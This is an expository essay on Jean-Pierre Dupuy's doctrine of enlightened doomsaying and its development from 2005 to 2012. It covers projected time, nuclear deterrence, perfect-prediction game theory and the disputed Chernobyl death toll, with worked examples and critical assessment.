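# Jean-Pierre Dupuy on catastrophe, 2005 to 2012

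## What Dupuy had argued by 2002, and the contradiction he left to resolve

Jean-Pierre Dupuy (born 1941) is a French engineer and philosopher who developed a doctrine he calls enlightened doomsaying (*catastrophisme éclairé*). It holds that people should treat a coming catastrophe as a settled part of the future in order to avert it. He set the doctrine out in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), whose subtitle means "when the impossible is certain", and over the next ten years he tried to repair it and extend it to other disasters.

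Dupuy trained in mathematics and logic at the École polytechnique, the French state's leading engineering school, and then at the École des Mines. He taught social and political philosophy at Polytechnique until 2006 and, according to Stanford University's page *Jean-Pierre Dupuy*, spent one quarter of each year teaching at Stanford. The interview *Time and Catastrophe* introduces him as the first chair of the ethics committee of France's nuclear safety authority.

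Dupuy's argument draws mainly on four thinkers. Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born critic of industrial society, gave him his starting point, the idea that the modern model of development contains the seeds of its own destruction. The journal *Futuribles* noted this influence when presenting Delannoy's review *Tenir l'impossible pour certain*. René Girard, the French theorist of imitation and sacrifice, influenced Dupuy's work on religion. The German philosopher Hans Jonas gave him an ethics centred on the future, and Jonas's friend Günther Anders, who wrote about the atomic bomb, gave him a way of speaking about future disasters as if they had already happened.

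After the 2002 book, the main works up to 2012 are these:

- *Avions-nous oublié le mal ?* (2002), on politics after the attacks of 11 September 2001
- *La Panique* (1991, new edition 2003), on panic
- *Petite métaphysique des tsunamis* (2005)
- *Retour de Tchernobyl* (2006), subtitled "diary of an angry man"
- *La marque du sacré* (2008 or 2009), on religion and reason
- *L'Avenir de l'économie* (2012), on escaping what he calls "economystification"

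Sources date Dupuy's *La marque du sacré* to either 2008 or 2009. Dupuy himself gives 2008 in the slides of a seminar he taught at Stanford in May 2009, reproduced in Chou (2009), *The Problem of Evil in Literature, Film, and Philosophy*. A German library catalogue also lists the book as Dupuy (2008), *La marque du sacré*. Open Library's entry, *La marque du sacré* (2009), gives the later year, as does the heading of a draft translation of one chapter, Dupuy's *Religion* (2009). Both catalogue records carry the same ISBN, so there is only one edition, and Open Library pairs its 2009 date with a shelf mark ending in 2008. The publisher probably printed the book late in 2008 and sold it from early 2009.

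Dupuy's 2002 book, *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*, began as a talk to officials. According to a note in the 2004 paperback, he gave the talk on 1 March 2001, at the opening session of a seminar on risk at the French state planning office. The 11 September attacks, which figure prominently in the book, came six months later. The English translation, *How to Think About Catastrophe*, did not appear until 2022, but Dupuy restated the case in shorter form, in French in *Principe de précaution et catastrophisme éclairé* (2003) and in English in a paper he read at Stanford in April 2005.

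### The case against precaution

Dupuy's argument starts from the prognosis that the rich countries' way of life can hardly last another fifty years, because cheap fossil fuel is running out, much of what remains lies in unstable regions, and the climate is warming. He thought the experts knew all this and had told successive governments, to no effect. Europe's official answer to such dangers was the precautionary principle, the legal rule that scientific uncertainty must not delay proportionate measures against grave or irreversible damage. Dupuy quotes it from France's Barnier law of 1995, which also requires that the measures come at an acceptable cost. (In the Stanford paper he credits the same words to the Maastricht treaty.) He points out that nobody can say what is proportionate to damage that nobody can describe. But he considers that objection too easy, and directs his criticism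 at the principle's assumptions about uncertainty, morality and why people fail to act.

Dupuy criticizes how economics came to treat uncertainty. In 1921 Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes separately distinguished risk, where observed frequencies supply a probability, from uncertainty, where they do not. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage made the distinction unnecessary. For Savage, a probability expresses only the coherence of a person's choices, so a person can assign one to anything. Suppose an engineer cannot tell whether a dam's yearly chance of failure is 1% or 3%, and finds the two equally likely. She averages them and decides just as she would if she knew the figure was 2%. On this view, precaution is just prevention with less precise probabilities, and every uncertainty is a gap in somebody's knowledge that research might fill.

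Dupuy replies that some uncertainty belongs to the things themselves. Ecosystems can absorb a lot of damage, then change abruptly once they pass some threshold. Far from the threshold, a cost-benefit analysis finds almost no cost, and close to it the analysis is pointless because all that matters is not crossing. Technical systems run on positive feedback, which can amplify a small early accident until the path it opened looks like destiny to the people on it. According to Childs's review of the English edition, *Making Catastrophe ‘Possible’*, Dupuy supports this with work he did with Henri Atlan and Moshe Koppel on an idea of the scientist Heinz von Foerster: the more rigid the ties between individuals, the more the whole seems to them to have its own dynamic that they cannot control. Some forecasts also change what they forecast. If investors learned today that a financial bubble would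 burst in June, they would sell immediately and the bubble would burst today.

These cases are not equally strong. The bubble's unpredictability is a matter of logic, so further study cannot remove it, although it only rules out forecasts that are public and believed. The ecosystem case is more doubtful. In the 2003 text, Dupuy adds that we do not even know where the thresholds are, but that is ordinary ignorance, which measurement can reduce. His general answer is that human beings are finite. Only an infinite calculator could predict the fall of a die, so the die is objectively uncertain for us, however much we learn. That seems right about dice, but it shows only that some uncertainty will always remain, not how far research can reduce it. His stronger point is that a rule triggered by uncertainty is useless to people who do not know they are uncertain.

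Dupuy begins his complaint about morality with an urn in which two thirds of the balls are black and one third white. A player betting on the colour of the next draw should always choose black, and that bet is still right when a white ball comes out and she loses. His other case is a man who drives home drunk in the rain, brakes too late at a red light and skids over the pedestrian crossing. The law, other people and the driver's own conscience will judge him differently depending on whether the crossing is empty or he kills a child there, even though he did the same thing in both cases. Philosophers call this moral luck. Dupuy takes the idea from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, in whose example a painter called "Gauguin" deserts his wife and children for Tahiti in the hope of painting masterpieces, and only success could justify him, if anything could.

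Dupuy puts humanity in Gauguin's position. It has staked itself on a technological path, and the verdict will depend on how things turn out, which no advance calculation of odds can capture. People can know now that they will be judged in retrospect, and they can still act so that their descendants never have to say "too late". Dupuy returned to this idea in *Penser les événements extrêmes* (2010), which opens with Al Gore's remarks at the end of his climate film about the question future generations will have to ask. The idea is an odd guide to action, though. Many people think the two drunk drivers are equally guilty and see the difference in punishment as a concession to feeling. Even someone who fully accepts moral luck learns nothing from it about how much to spend on which danger.

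Dupuy puts most weight on the claim that people fail to act because they do not believe what they know, whereas the precautionary principle presupposes that they do not know enough. He observes that governments did not practise prevention before anyone talked of precaution either; they waited for the disaster and then responded. He cites the English researcher David Fleming, who drew an "inverse principle of risk evaluation" from a number of cases: a community's readiness to admit a risk depends on whether it thinks solutions exist. Dupuy's standing example is global warming. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he grants that forecasts for the end of the century range from two to six degrees Celsius, but attributes half of that range to doubt about what people will do to cut emissions. He argues that it would be absurd to say that we fail to act because we cannot predict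 our own reaction.

The wording is puzzling, because on the usual account knowing something requires believing it. The abstract of *The Precautionary Principle and Enlightened Doomsaying* (2013) offers a more plausible version, in which people fail to turn what they know into beliefs that move them to act. Dupuy also softened the claim when he wrote with a colleague. In the Stanford paper, he argues that uncertainty is not the obstacle at all. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005) say that it is not the only obstacle, and admit that people sometimes see a catastrophe coming and adjust. This weaker claim is easier to defend, and it leaves some role for precaution. The French economist Olivier Godard would defend the precautionary principle more fully.

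In 2003 Dupuy's list of known facts included the claim that the techniques for extracting fossil fuel had reached their limits. But this is a prediction about future knowledge, not a known fact, and a few pages later he argues that no one can make such predictions.

### Impossible beforehand, ordinary afterwards

Dupuy's explanation of why a well-founded warning is so hard to believe comes from the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who described how he felt on 4 August 1914 when he learned that Germany had declared war on France. Bergson was appalled, but he also admired how easily so huge an event had passed from the abstract into the concrete. Until that day the war had seemed to him "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible".

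Bergson resolved this by considering art. He held that an artist creates the possible at the same time as the real. Nobody can pick out a symphony from among the possible symphonies until someone composes it, but once it exists, it seems always to have been possible. Dupuy applies this to destruction. Before a catastrophe, people have nothing to believe in, and afterwards the event looks like a normal part of the world. He notes that less than a month after the World Trade Center fell, American officials had to remind the public how grave the attack had been. He goes further than Bergson's memory strictly allows when he says that a catastrophe, in occurring, begins to have always been necessary.

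This makes prevention thankless. To prevent a disaster, people must believe in it before it happens, but if they succeed, it seems impossible again and their efforts look wasted.

### Two kinds of time

Jonas had met a related difficulty in ethics. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* he called for an "ethics of the future", meaning an ethics for the sake of the future, not one that people would adopt some day. He argued that modern technology can do such lasting harm that we have a duty to foresee its consequences. But the same power sets off processes too complex to foresee, and nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do. He thought that only a change in metaphysics could resolve this, and Dupuy agreed. Dupuy did not want to rest the case on what we owe to future people, because he thought nobody can take a genuinely personal interest in them. Theories of justice built on reciprocity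 fail here anyway, because later generations can give nothing back to earlier ones. Dupuy thought the fault was our habit of treating the future as unreal. We reason that since we are free to act otherwise, there is as yet no fact about what we will do, and so nothing ahead of us to fear. He calls this inference a fallacy, though in the 2005 paper he refers readers elsewhere for the proof.

Dupuy calls the ordinary picture of time "occurring time" (*temps de l'histoire* in the French texts). It is shaped like a decision tree. The past is fixed, the future is open, and at each fork one branch becomes actual while the others remain things that could have happened.

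In projected time (*temps du projet*), the future is fixed, and past and future determine each other in a loop. People react to the future they expect, and their reactions produce the future that comes. Predicting in projected time means looking for a fixed point, a forecast that comes true when people hear it and act on it. Anything that belongs neither to the present nor to the future is impossible.

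Ordinary prevention makes sense only if time branches like a tree. If drivers hear on the radio that the motorway will be jammed at five, they may take another road, and the jam never forms. The jam was on a branch they avoided, and it will always be true that it could have happened. In projected time, what never happens was never possible, so there was no jam to prevent and no reason to take the other road.

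### The prophet who must be wrong

Dupuy still wanted projected time, because people can believe in a fixed future. The loop between a forecast and the actions it prompts closes easily when the future is welcome. His model is postwar French economic planning, which aimed at a picture of the future attractive and credible enough to make people bring it about. A forecast of catastrophe breaks the loop. If people believe it and manage to prevent the catastrophe, the forecast was false. If they do not believe it, it may well come true, but it has done no good.

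Dupuy's Stanford slides name the problem after the biblical prophet Jonah, who announced that Nineveh would fall in forty days. His warning led the people to repent, so God spared the city and the prophecy did not come true. Voltaire's *Zadig* contains a grim version of the same problem. A hermit murders a young man and explains that the victim would have killed his own aunt within a year and Zadig within two. The hermit says this future was written, yet after the murder it can no longer happen.

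Jonas argued that prophets of doom speak in order to avert what they announce, so it would be the height of injustice to mock them later because things turned out well: "To have been wrong may have been their merit." This is a strong defence of the alarmist's reputation, and Dupuy admires it. He was still quoting the passage in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), against the French "collapsologists", writers who expect industrial society to collapse and who, he complained, cite it incompletely.

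It does not help with the logic, however. Jonas can excuse the prophet only by reading the prophecy as a conditional statement about what would have happened had nobody listened. That reading puts the prophecy back on the branching tree, where the catastrophe is one possibility among several and, if Dupuy is right about Bergson, nobody quite believes in it. In projected time, the forecast has to describe what will actually happen. Dupuy therefore needed a catastrophe that remains part of the future even when people avoid it. He already had an answer in outline, which depends on a small remaining chance of accident.

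## From 2005: how a fixed future could still be averted

Dupuy's solution takes up only the last pages of the paper he read at Stanford in April 2005. He said he had no room for the technical metaphysics and would give only a sketch. In later versions he usually introduced the problem with a story.

### Mourning tomorrow's dead

The story comes from Günther Anders, who retold the biblical flood more than once. In the version Dupuy quotes, Noah is tired of announcing a disaster that never comes and that nobody takes seriously. One day he puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only someone mourning a child or a wife may wear, and walks into the city. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. Noah tells them that many people have died, and that they themselves are the dead. Amused, they ask when it happened, and he says it happened tomorrow. The day after tomorrow, he explains, the flood will be something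 that has been, and nobody will be left to weep for the dead, so he has come to weep for them today. Then he goes home, washes off the ashes and goes to his workshop. That evening a carpenter knocks and says, "Let me help you build an ark, so that it may become false." A roofer joins them later, because it is already raining over the mountains.

Noah's earlier warnings failed, but he succeeds when he speaks of the flood as a fact and makes his listeners look back on it. Dupuy thinks this shows how to solve his own problem, but the problem in the parable is easier. An ark saves people without stopping the flood, so the flood can come exactly as Noah said and only the deaths "become false". Dupuy wants to avert the catastrophe itself and still have the forecast come true.

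### The forecaster and the accident

Dupuy uses "prophet" here in a purely secular sense, to mean a forecaster who looks for the fixed point. She works out how people would react to each announcement she might make, and chooses the one their reaction will make true.

Dupuy's best example is again French economic planning, as Pierre Massé conceived it. The planners were to announce a future that people would both want and believe in, a description Dupuy takes from the economist Roger Guesnerie. Suppose the plan announces rapid growth. A steelmaker who believes it builds a new mill, the builders hire workers, the workers buy cars, and the economy grows as announced.

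Dupuy then tries the same recipe on an unwanted future. It fails as Jonah's prophecy did, because people who heed the forecast make it false. He repairs the recipe by adding "barring an accident" to the claim that people will prevent the catastrophe.

Dupuy gives the accident a small probability, ε. If deterrence worked perfectly, there would be no catastrophe in the future, so people would have nothing to fear and no reason to act. The catastrophe must therefore keep some probability, and Dupuy concludes that deterrence works with probability 1 − ε *because* it fails with probability ε. In ordinary branching time that would be a tautology, since anything that fails 1% of the time works the other 99%. He denies that it is a tautology in projected time, because there it stops being true when ε is exactly zero.

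Dupuy also argues that the accident has to be actual, rather than a branch that events might or might not take. In projected time, whatever never happens was never possible, so a merely possible catastrophe would not influence anyone. He says the accident is "inscribed" in the one future there is, like a slip of the pen, and he compares that future to a quantum system in a superposition of two states, one with the catastrophe and one without.

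It is hard to see how a single fixed future that contains an event with a weight of 1% differs from the event's having a 1% chance. In physics, superposed states interfere with each other, and experiments can detect this interference. Dupuy names no counterpart to it in human affairs.

In *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), the philosopher Corry Shores makes the most patient attempt to explain the theory. He notes that Dupuy wants a metaphysics of time to be consistent and useful, but does not require it to be true. On Shores's reading, people should pick a date after the expected catastrophe and say now that the catastrophe will necessarily have happened by then. If the date arrives without a catastrophe, the statement becomes false from that moment on, although it was true when they made it. Shores grants that this is consistent, but asks whether people would then pick a new date. After several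 dates had passed without a catastrophe, the record of predictions and outcomes would look very much like a branching tree. He also asks why anyone who fully accepted projected time would not simply fix on a good future.

Shores also sketches a simpler version, in which the catastrophe is certain but has no date, and people can always postpone it. Dupuy comes close to this in *The War That Must Not Occur* when he writes that people must regard catastrophe as necessary but may be able to postpone it for ever. But an event postponed for ever never happens, and in projected time an event that never happens is impossible.

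Shores mainly worries that Dupuy's approach may not work in practice, because it needs everyone to coordinate on the same future and people who profit from fossil fuels have little reason to join in. Shores prefers a model drawn from the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, in which the future does branch and opposing groups fight over which way it goes.

### The argument in numbers

A small example, not Dupuy's own, makes the logic easier to check. Let q be the chance of disaster that a forecaster announces, and let f(q) be the chance of disaster after people react to her forecast. Her forecast is self-consistent if f(q) = q.

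Suppose that if she announces no danger, people do nothing and disaster is certain, so f(0) = 1. If she announces any danger, they do everything they can and only a 1% chance of disaster remains, so f(q) = 0.01 for every q above 0. Announcing certain doom, as Jonah did, is then wrong because the chance falls to 1%, and announcing perfect safety is wrong because it brings on the disaster. The only accurate announcement is a 1% chance, since f(0.01) = 0.01.

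Replacing 1% with any other positive ε would still leave ε as the only self-consistent forecast. But if prevention never fails, ε is zero and no forecast is self-consistent, because announcing zero brings disaster and announcing anything higher brings complete safety. This is the break that Dupuy found at ε = 0, and school algebra is enough to derive it.

The example assumes that people respond to a one-in-a-million warning as energetically as to a certainty. Suppose instead that they ignored any danger below 5%. They would do nothing if told the risk was 1%, and disaster would follow, but if told it was 5% or more, they would act and cut the risk to 1%. Once again, no forecast would be self-consistent. For a forecast to be self-consistent, the accident must still be likely enough to frighten people after they have done all they can to prevent it, and there is no guarantee that it will be.

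People might also take more precautions as the announced risk rises. Let f(q) = 0.5(1 − q), so that the chance of disaster is one half if the forecaster announces no danger and falls steadily to zero as the announced chance rises to one. Solving q = 0.5(1 − q) gives q = 1/3. If she announces a one-in-three chance, people do just enough to leave a one-in-three chance. A fixed point exists here even though people who expected certain disaster would always prevent it. The argument therefore fails at ε = 0 because people jump suddenly from doing nothing to perfect prevention. The example also shows that a forecast can be self-consistent and still leave a substantial chance of disaster.

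Social scientists had worked this out half a century earlier. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about economic ones, showed that a public prediction can be correct even though people react to it, provided that the reaction varies continuously with the prediction and stays within bounds. If the forecast and the result are each a single number from 0 to 1, a graph of the result against the forecast is an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right. It must somewhere meet the diagonal, where forecast and result are equal. The curve in the 1% example jumps at zero, so the theorem does not apply, and the curve has a fixed point only because ε is positive.

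Neither example needs a new metaphysics of time. The future can branch in the ordinary way, with a 1% or one-third chance of disaster, and the forecast is a true statement of that chance. Dupuy could still say that the metaphysics matters because it changes f. People may ignore a 1% chance of disaster if they regard it as one branch among several, but do everything they can to prevent it if they regard it as part of their future. This is the most promising defence of projected time, but it is a testable claim about how people behave, and Dupuy supports it with Bergson's memory and Anders's parable.

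### Nuclear deterrence

Dupuy says nuclear war gave him the template for projected time. The puzzle is why nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Many people credit deterrence, but Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, credited luck.

Two old arguments suggest that deterrence cannot work. One, which Dupuy (2021) explains in *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, is that the threat is not credible. A country that had already lost part of its territory to a first strike would gain nothing by striking back, and would set off an escalation that destroyed both sides. A rational leader would therefore not retaliate, and a rational enemy knows that. American officials recognised this problem. In a letter to Inference (2018), the engineer Martin Hellman quotes a secret 1980 Senate hearing at which John Glenn complained that he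 got lost in what was credible and what was not. Harold Brown, then defence secretary, replied, "That is why we sound a little crazy when we talk about it."

The other argument is that perfect deterrence defeats itself. Criminal law deters people partly because some of them break it and the rest see the punishment. Nuclear deterrence can't rely on such examples, because even one failure would be too many. But if it never fails, a potential attacker has no evidence of how the other side would respond.

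Some strategists and philosophers answered with existential deterrence, the view that nuclear weapons deter by existing, without any explicit threat. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1973 that "their being there is quite enough", and the philosopher David Lewis said, "You don't tangle with tigers". An enemy doesn't need to wonder whether its opponent sincerely intends to retaliate, because in the confusion of war the weapons might go off whatever anyone intended.

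Brodie added that deterrence works well largely because people fear it may fail in some great crisis. Dupuy finds his ε in this remark. He distinguishes it from Richard Nixon's "madman theory", in which a leader deliberately pretends to be out of control, because the accident he has in mind is not part of anyone's strategy. But he is not satisfied with existential deterrence. Inference's *Mad Made World*, an essay adapted from his French, objects that the tiger deters a state only if that state believes others are in awe of its own power, which brings back the problem of guessing about beliefs. Dupuy's own answer is that both the war and its absence belong to the fixed future. Deterrence can work because that future includes the war, and because it also includes the absence of war, the two sides are not bound to destroy each other.

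Brodie's point doesn't depend on any of this. A leader who regards the future as open can still think a confrontation carries a 1% chance of annihilation, and that is an excellent reason to avoid it. By Dupuy's own account, American and Russian strategists hold that only a moderate probability of mutual annihilation can deter a limited attack, which is a form of existential deterrence that allows for more than one possible future.

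The formula with ε also doesn't account for time. If the risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Hellman assumed a much lower risk, one in 500 a year, and found that it came to nearly one in six over a 90-year lifetime, the odds in Russian roulette. Dupuy gratefully accepted his points.

These sums show how a catastrophe can, in an ordinary sense, be bound to come and yet people can avert it. At any constant yearly risk, war becomes almost certain over a long enough time. But a risk of 0.1% a year comes to less than 10% over a century, and a risk that started at 1% and halved every year would never add up to more than 2%.

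Dupuy thinks that the reasoning needed to show deterrence is rational also shows it is immoral. Defenders of deterrence distinguish threatening to kill millions of people from killing them, and say the purpose of the threat is to avoid having to carry it out. Dupuy argues that in projected time the potential and the actual coincide, so a state able to kill a billion people has in a sense already killed them. But if the war has only the small weight ε in the future, it is strange to blame anyone as though it had happened.

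### Promises between perfect predictors

Projected time is related to a more rigorous idea in game theory. In a 2000 paper, Dupuy conjectured that players who predict each other perfectly would always reach exactly one outcome, and that this outcome would be Pareto-optimal, meaning no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy proved this in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2015) for finite games with no element of chance, in which the players move in turn, see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between two outcomes.

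The proof relies on a distinction between causing something and being counterfactually linked to it. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or also take a second box that visibly holds a thousand dollars. A predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box only if she foresaw that the player would take it alone. Some people take both boxes because their choice cannot change what is in the closed one. Others take only the closed box, reasoning that if they had chosen differently, she would have predicted differently. Fourny (2019), in *Contingent free choice*, argues that this second view leaves people free, since they could have acted otherwise, and requires no causal influence on the past.

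A game about keeping a promise shows how it works. If Peter refuses to deal with Mary, both get 0. If he trusts her, she can keep her promise, which gives them 1 each, or break it, which gives him −1 and her 2. In standard game theory, players reason backwards from the last move. Mary would rather have 2 than 1, so she would break her promise. Peter foresees this and refuses, so both get 0.

Perfect predictors look for an outcome that would still happen if they both knew it in advance. If both knew that the game would end in (−1,2), Peter would refuse at the start and take 0, so the game could not end that way and they rule it out. Peter now compares 0 with the 1 he is sure to get by trusting Mary, and he trusts her. She keeps her promise, because if she were going to break it, he would have foreseen that and would not have given her the choice.

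The theorem does not extend to every game. Fourny (2019) notes in *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* that there may be no such outcome when players choose without seeing each other's moves.

The proof does not support ε either. It excludes chance moves, so it has no place for an accident. And when predicting an outcome would lead someone to prevent it, Fourny and colleagues discard that outcome completely rather than leaving it a residual weight.

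Their method makes promises believable, but not nuclear threats, as another small example shows. Suppose an attacker can hold back, for payoffs of (0,0), or strike. If it strikes, the victim can give in, for (1,−1), or retaliate, for (−10,−10). An attacker who foresaw retaliation would hold back, so the players rule retaliation out, just as Peter and Mary ruled out the broken promise. The attacker then prefers 1 to 0, so it strikes and the victim gives in. To make the threat deter even a perfect predictor, Dupuy has to add the accident as a separate assumption.

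### Is projected time only psychology?

At Dupuy's Stanford seminar in May 2009, someone suggested that projected time was a psychological device and had nothing to do with metaphysics. According to Chou's notes, Dupuy disliked this description. He recalled that on 12 September 2001 everyone was saying that the worst had become possible, and he said that modern institutions already contain his metaphysics of time. For example, pollsters tell people the result of an election before they vote, and people take it as news about what is going to happen.

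The 2005 paper has a longer list that includes forecasts of growth, inflation, greenhouse gases and the next day's traffic. Everyone knows that we make these futures ourselves, yet we listen to the forecasts as if the outcomes were already fixed. Dupuy observes that hardly anyone finds this scandalous, except occasionally when voting.

Dupuy is right that people often coordinate by treating a forecast as settled. Whole institutions depend on this habit, so projected time is more than a private attitude, but that doesn't show that the future is fixed. Simon explained how a published poll could be correct even if the future is open, and Dupuy himself recommends projected time as useful rather than true, which concedes most of the objection. His use of traffic forecasts also weakens his case. In 2005 he listed them among the everyday cases of projected time, but in his later essay on concern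 for the future, radio traffic reports are his example of ordinary prevention.

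## 2005 to 2012: the tsunami, Chernobyl and the sacred

In December 2004 a tsunami killed more than 200,000 people around the Indian Ocean. Afanasov writes in *"Mourning for the Future", or the Cartography of Apocalypse* (2020) that Dupuy at first said he had nothing to say about it, because his doctrine concerned disasters for which people bear some responsibility. He then wrote a short book, *Petite métaphysique des tsunamis* (2005), about why people treat some natural disasters as crimes and some crimes as natural disasters.

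### From Lisbon to Sumatra

On 1 November 1755 an earthquake, a fire and a tsunami destroyed Lisbon. The disaster discredited the philosopher Leibniz's defence of God, which held that God had chosen the best of all possible worlds and that every apparent evil was a sacrifice the good of the whole required. Dupuy went over this history again in *Un paradis habité par des meurtriers sans méchanceté* (2011), a lecture he gave in Tokyo. Voltaire concluded that people must accept events as they come and will never know how causes and effects are linked. Rousseau replied that God was not punishing anyone and that the causes were human, such as people crowding into large cities. In *Émile* he told man to stop looking for the author of evil, because "that author is yourself".

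Dupuy thinks Rousseau's view that people are responsible for the harm disasters do has prevailed. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the *New York Times* called it a man-made disaster, because nobody had maintained the levees properly for years and Louisiana's national guardsmen were away in Iraq. Critics said something similar about the Asian tsunami, since developers and fish farmers had destroyed coral reefs and mangroves that might have slowed the wave.

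With Auschwitz and Hiroshima, the confusion is reversed, and people describe human acts as natural disasters. Günther Anders visited Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1958 and wrote in his diary that the survivors never mentioned any culprits and spoke of the bombing as if it had been an earthquake, an asteroid or a tsunami. Dupuy adds that European Jews call the Nazi genocide the Shoah, a word he translates as "natural disaster" and specifically "tidal wave".

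His explanation is that we expect a great crime to have a very wicked perpetrator. Hannah Arendt reported on the trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann and found a man who lacked imagination. Anders thought that everyone now shares this failing, because people can do far more damage than they can imagine. *A Paradise Inhabited by Murderers Deprived of Wickedness* (Dupuy, 2021), a shorter English version of the lecture, gives his prediction as "a paradise inhabited by murderers without wickedness and victims without hatred". When people cannot find malice to match the harm, they describe the harm in the language of nature.

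The examples are weaker than the idea. *Shoah* is a general Hebrew word for ruin or catastrophe. The survivors Anders met lived in a country the United States had occupied until 1952 and was then defending, which gave them other reasons not to mention the culprits. Hiroshima is an awkward example of harm without malice, because the people who ordered the bombing meant to destroy a city, and in Tokyo Dupuy himself classed it as deliberate evil.

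The 2005 book itself gives a good reason to think that moral language still works. Dupuy borrows a question from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe: if the Allies had forced Germany to surrender in early 1945 by wiping out the civilians of two cities in the Ruhr, how would that have differed from what the Nazis did in Poland, or from Hiroshima? Anyone who finds the question hard to dismiss is already judging Hiroshima as a crime.

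Industrial harm fits Dupuy's description better, and he relies on Ivan Illich to explain it. Illich's term "counterproductivity" means that beyond a certain size, an institution defeats its own purpose, so that medicine damages health and transport slows people down. Dupuy worked with Illich on the French version of *Medical Nemesis* in 1975. In *Pensar lo más cerca del apocalipsis* (2009), a Spanish translation of the first chapter of *La marque du sacré*, he says that the chapter of *Medical Nemesis* setting out the general theory was essentially his own. He says people spend over a quarter of their waking lives on transport, including the hours they work to pay for it, but don't notice because they think of work as a benefit. Dupuy concludes that we now have more to fear from "industrialists of good" than from the wicked. His main example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose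 mission is to promote peace, health and prosperity through atomic energy.

### Counting the dead of Chernobyl

In August 2005 Dupuy attended a summer course in Ukraine on the consequences of the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986. He spent a week in Kiev, a day in the contaminated zone and a few hours near the wrecked reactor. In *The catastrophe of Chernobyl twenty years later* (2007), he recalls that people there spoke of hundreds of thousands of deaths. Back in Paris, he read an official UN account that put the toll at a few dozen so far and perhaps 4,000 eventually. The contrast led him to write *Retour de Tchernobyl*.

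The figures from Kiev are hearsay, and at least one is not credible. Dupuy heard that 15,000 of the people who had left Pripyat, the plant workers' town, seemed to have died in Kiev's hospitals within six months. That would be nearly a third of the town's 48,000 inhabitants. In *Chernobyl at 40 years* (2026), Robert Gale, a physician who went to Moscow to treat the worst radiation cases, counts 29 deaths among more than 200 people who received high doses. The townspeople cannot plausibly have died at twice the rate of the most heavily irradiated patients.

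Dupuy's main argument starts from the official figure, so it doesn't depend on these. WHO announced the UN's estimate in *Chernobyl* (2005), a press release for the Chernobyl Forum, a group of eight UN agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. The release opened with a total of up to 4,000 eventual deaths. Further down, WHO explained that this figure covered about 600,000 people: 200,000 emergency workers, 116,000 evacuees and 270,000 residents of the most contaminated areas. Most of the 4,000 deaths were predicted. Doctors cannot tell a cancer caused by radiation from any other, and a rise of about 3% in cancer deaths would be hard to detect even in this group.

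The prediction is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that harm is proportional to dose, even at the smallest doses. Dupuy argues that anyone who uses the model for 600,000 people should also use it for the many millions who received less radiation. He says this gives 30,000 or 40,000 deaths.

Tiny doses can add up. Suppose an accident gives 100 million people 1 millisievert each, about as much as an average European receives from natural sources in a year. At a risk of 5% per sievert, their combined dose of 100,000 sieverts will kill 5,000 of them, yet each person's risk of dying of cancer rises by only 1 in 20,000. If 20% of people die of cancer anyway, there will be about 20 million cancer deaths without the accident, and that total will typically vary by about 4,000 in either direction by chance (√(100,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.8)). Even a perfect cancer registry could not reliably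 detect the extra 5,000.

Dupuy reports the physicist Georges Charpak's argument for the model but does not defend the model himself. Radiation damages cells in much the same way as the spontaneous accidents that cause ordinary cancers, so a small dose *d* adds to a large amount of existing damage *b*. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so if risk is a smooth function *R* of total damage, the extra risk, *R*(*b* + *d*) − *R*(*b*), is close to *R*′(*b*) × *d*, which is proportional to the dose. The argument assumes that cells respond to both kinds of damage in the same way and have no special way of repairing small amounts of radiation damage.

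Dupuy was wrong to say that the official estimate left out everyone else. In its 2005 report, which Gronlund quotes in *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?* (2011), the Forum expected cancer deaths among 5 million other residents to rise by less than 1%. Gronlund points out that 1% would mean 10,000 deaths. In a report the next year, the Forum put the number at 5,000, making 9,000 in all. But neither report gave a figure for the rest of Europe, and WHO presented 4,000 as the total in its opening sentence.

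Cardis, Krewski and colleagues (2006), in *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe*, did estimate deaths for 40 European countries. Their model, which was more detailed than the simple method above, gave 16,000 deaths by 2065. The simple method gives about 14,000 when applied to their average dose of 0.5 millisieverts over the first twenty years. Gronlund, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, included the rest of the Northern Hemisphere and multiplied a total dose of 465,000 sieverts by 0.057 deaths per sievert.

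| Source | People covered | Predicted deaths (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | 600,000 most exposed | 4,000 |
| Chernobyl Forum, 2006 | about 6 million | 9,000 |
| Cardis and colleagues | 570 million Europeans | 16,000 (6,700 to 38,000) |
| Gronlund | Northern Hemisphere | 27,000 (12,000 to 57,000) |
| Dupuy | everyone exposed | 30,000 to 40,000 |

Dupuy was therefore right that applying the model consistently gives tens of thousands of deaths, although his figure is higher than the central estimates. A 2009 book by Alexey Yablokov and two colleagues put the toll at well over 200,000, but Gronlund discounts it because its authors do not clearly explain how they compiled their material.

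The main international bodies on radiation choose not to do this calculation. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice underlies most national dose limits, recommended in 2007 against calculating cancer deaths by adding up trivial doses over large populations. UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, declined in its 2008 report to project deaths among people who received low doses from Chernobyl, because it considered the uncertainties unacceptable. At such doses, the evidence is too weak to establish how much the risk rises with dose, and an error that hardly matters in estimating one worker's risk can change the estimate for a continent by thousands of deaths. The ICRP still uses the linear model to set dose limits because it is reasonable for limits to err on the side of caution, whereas a death toll is supposed to be accurate.

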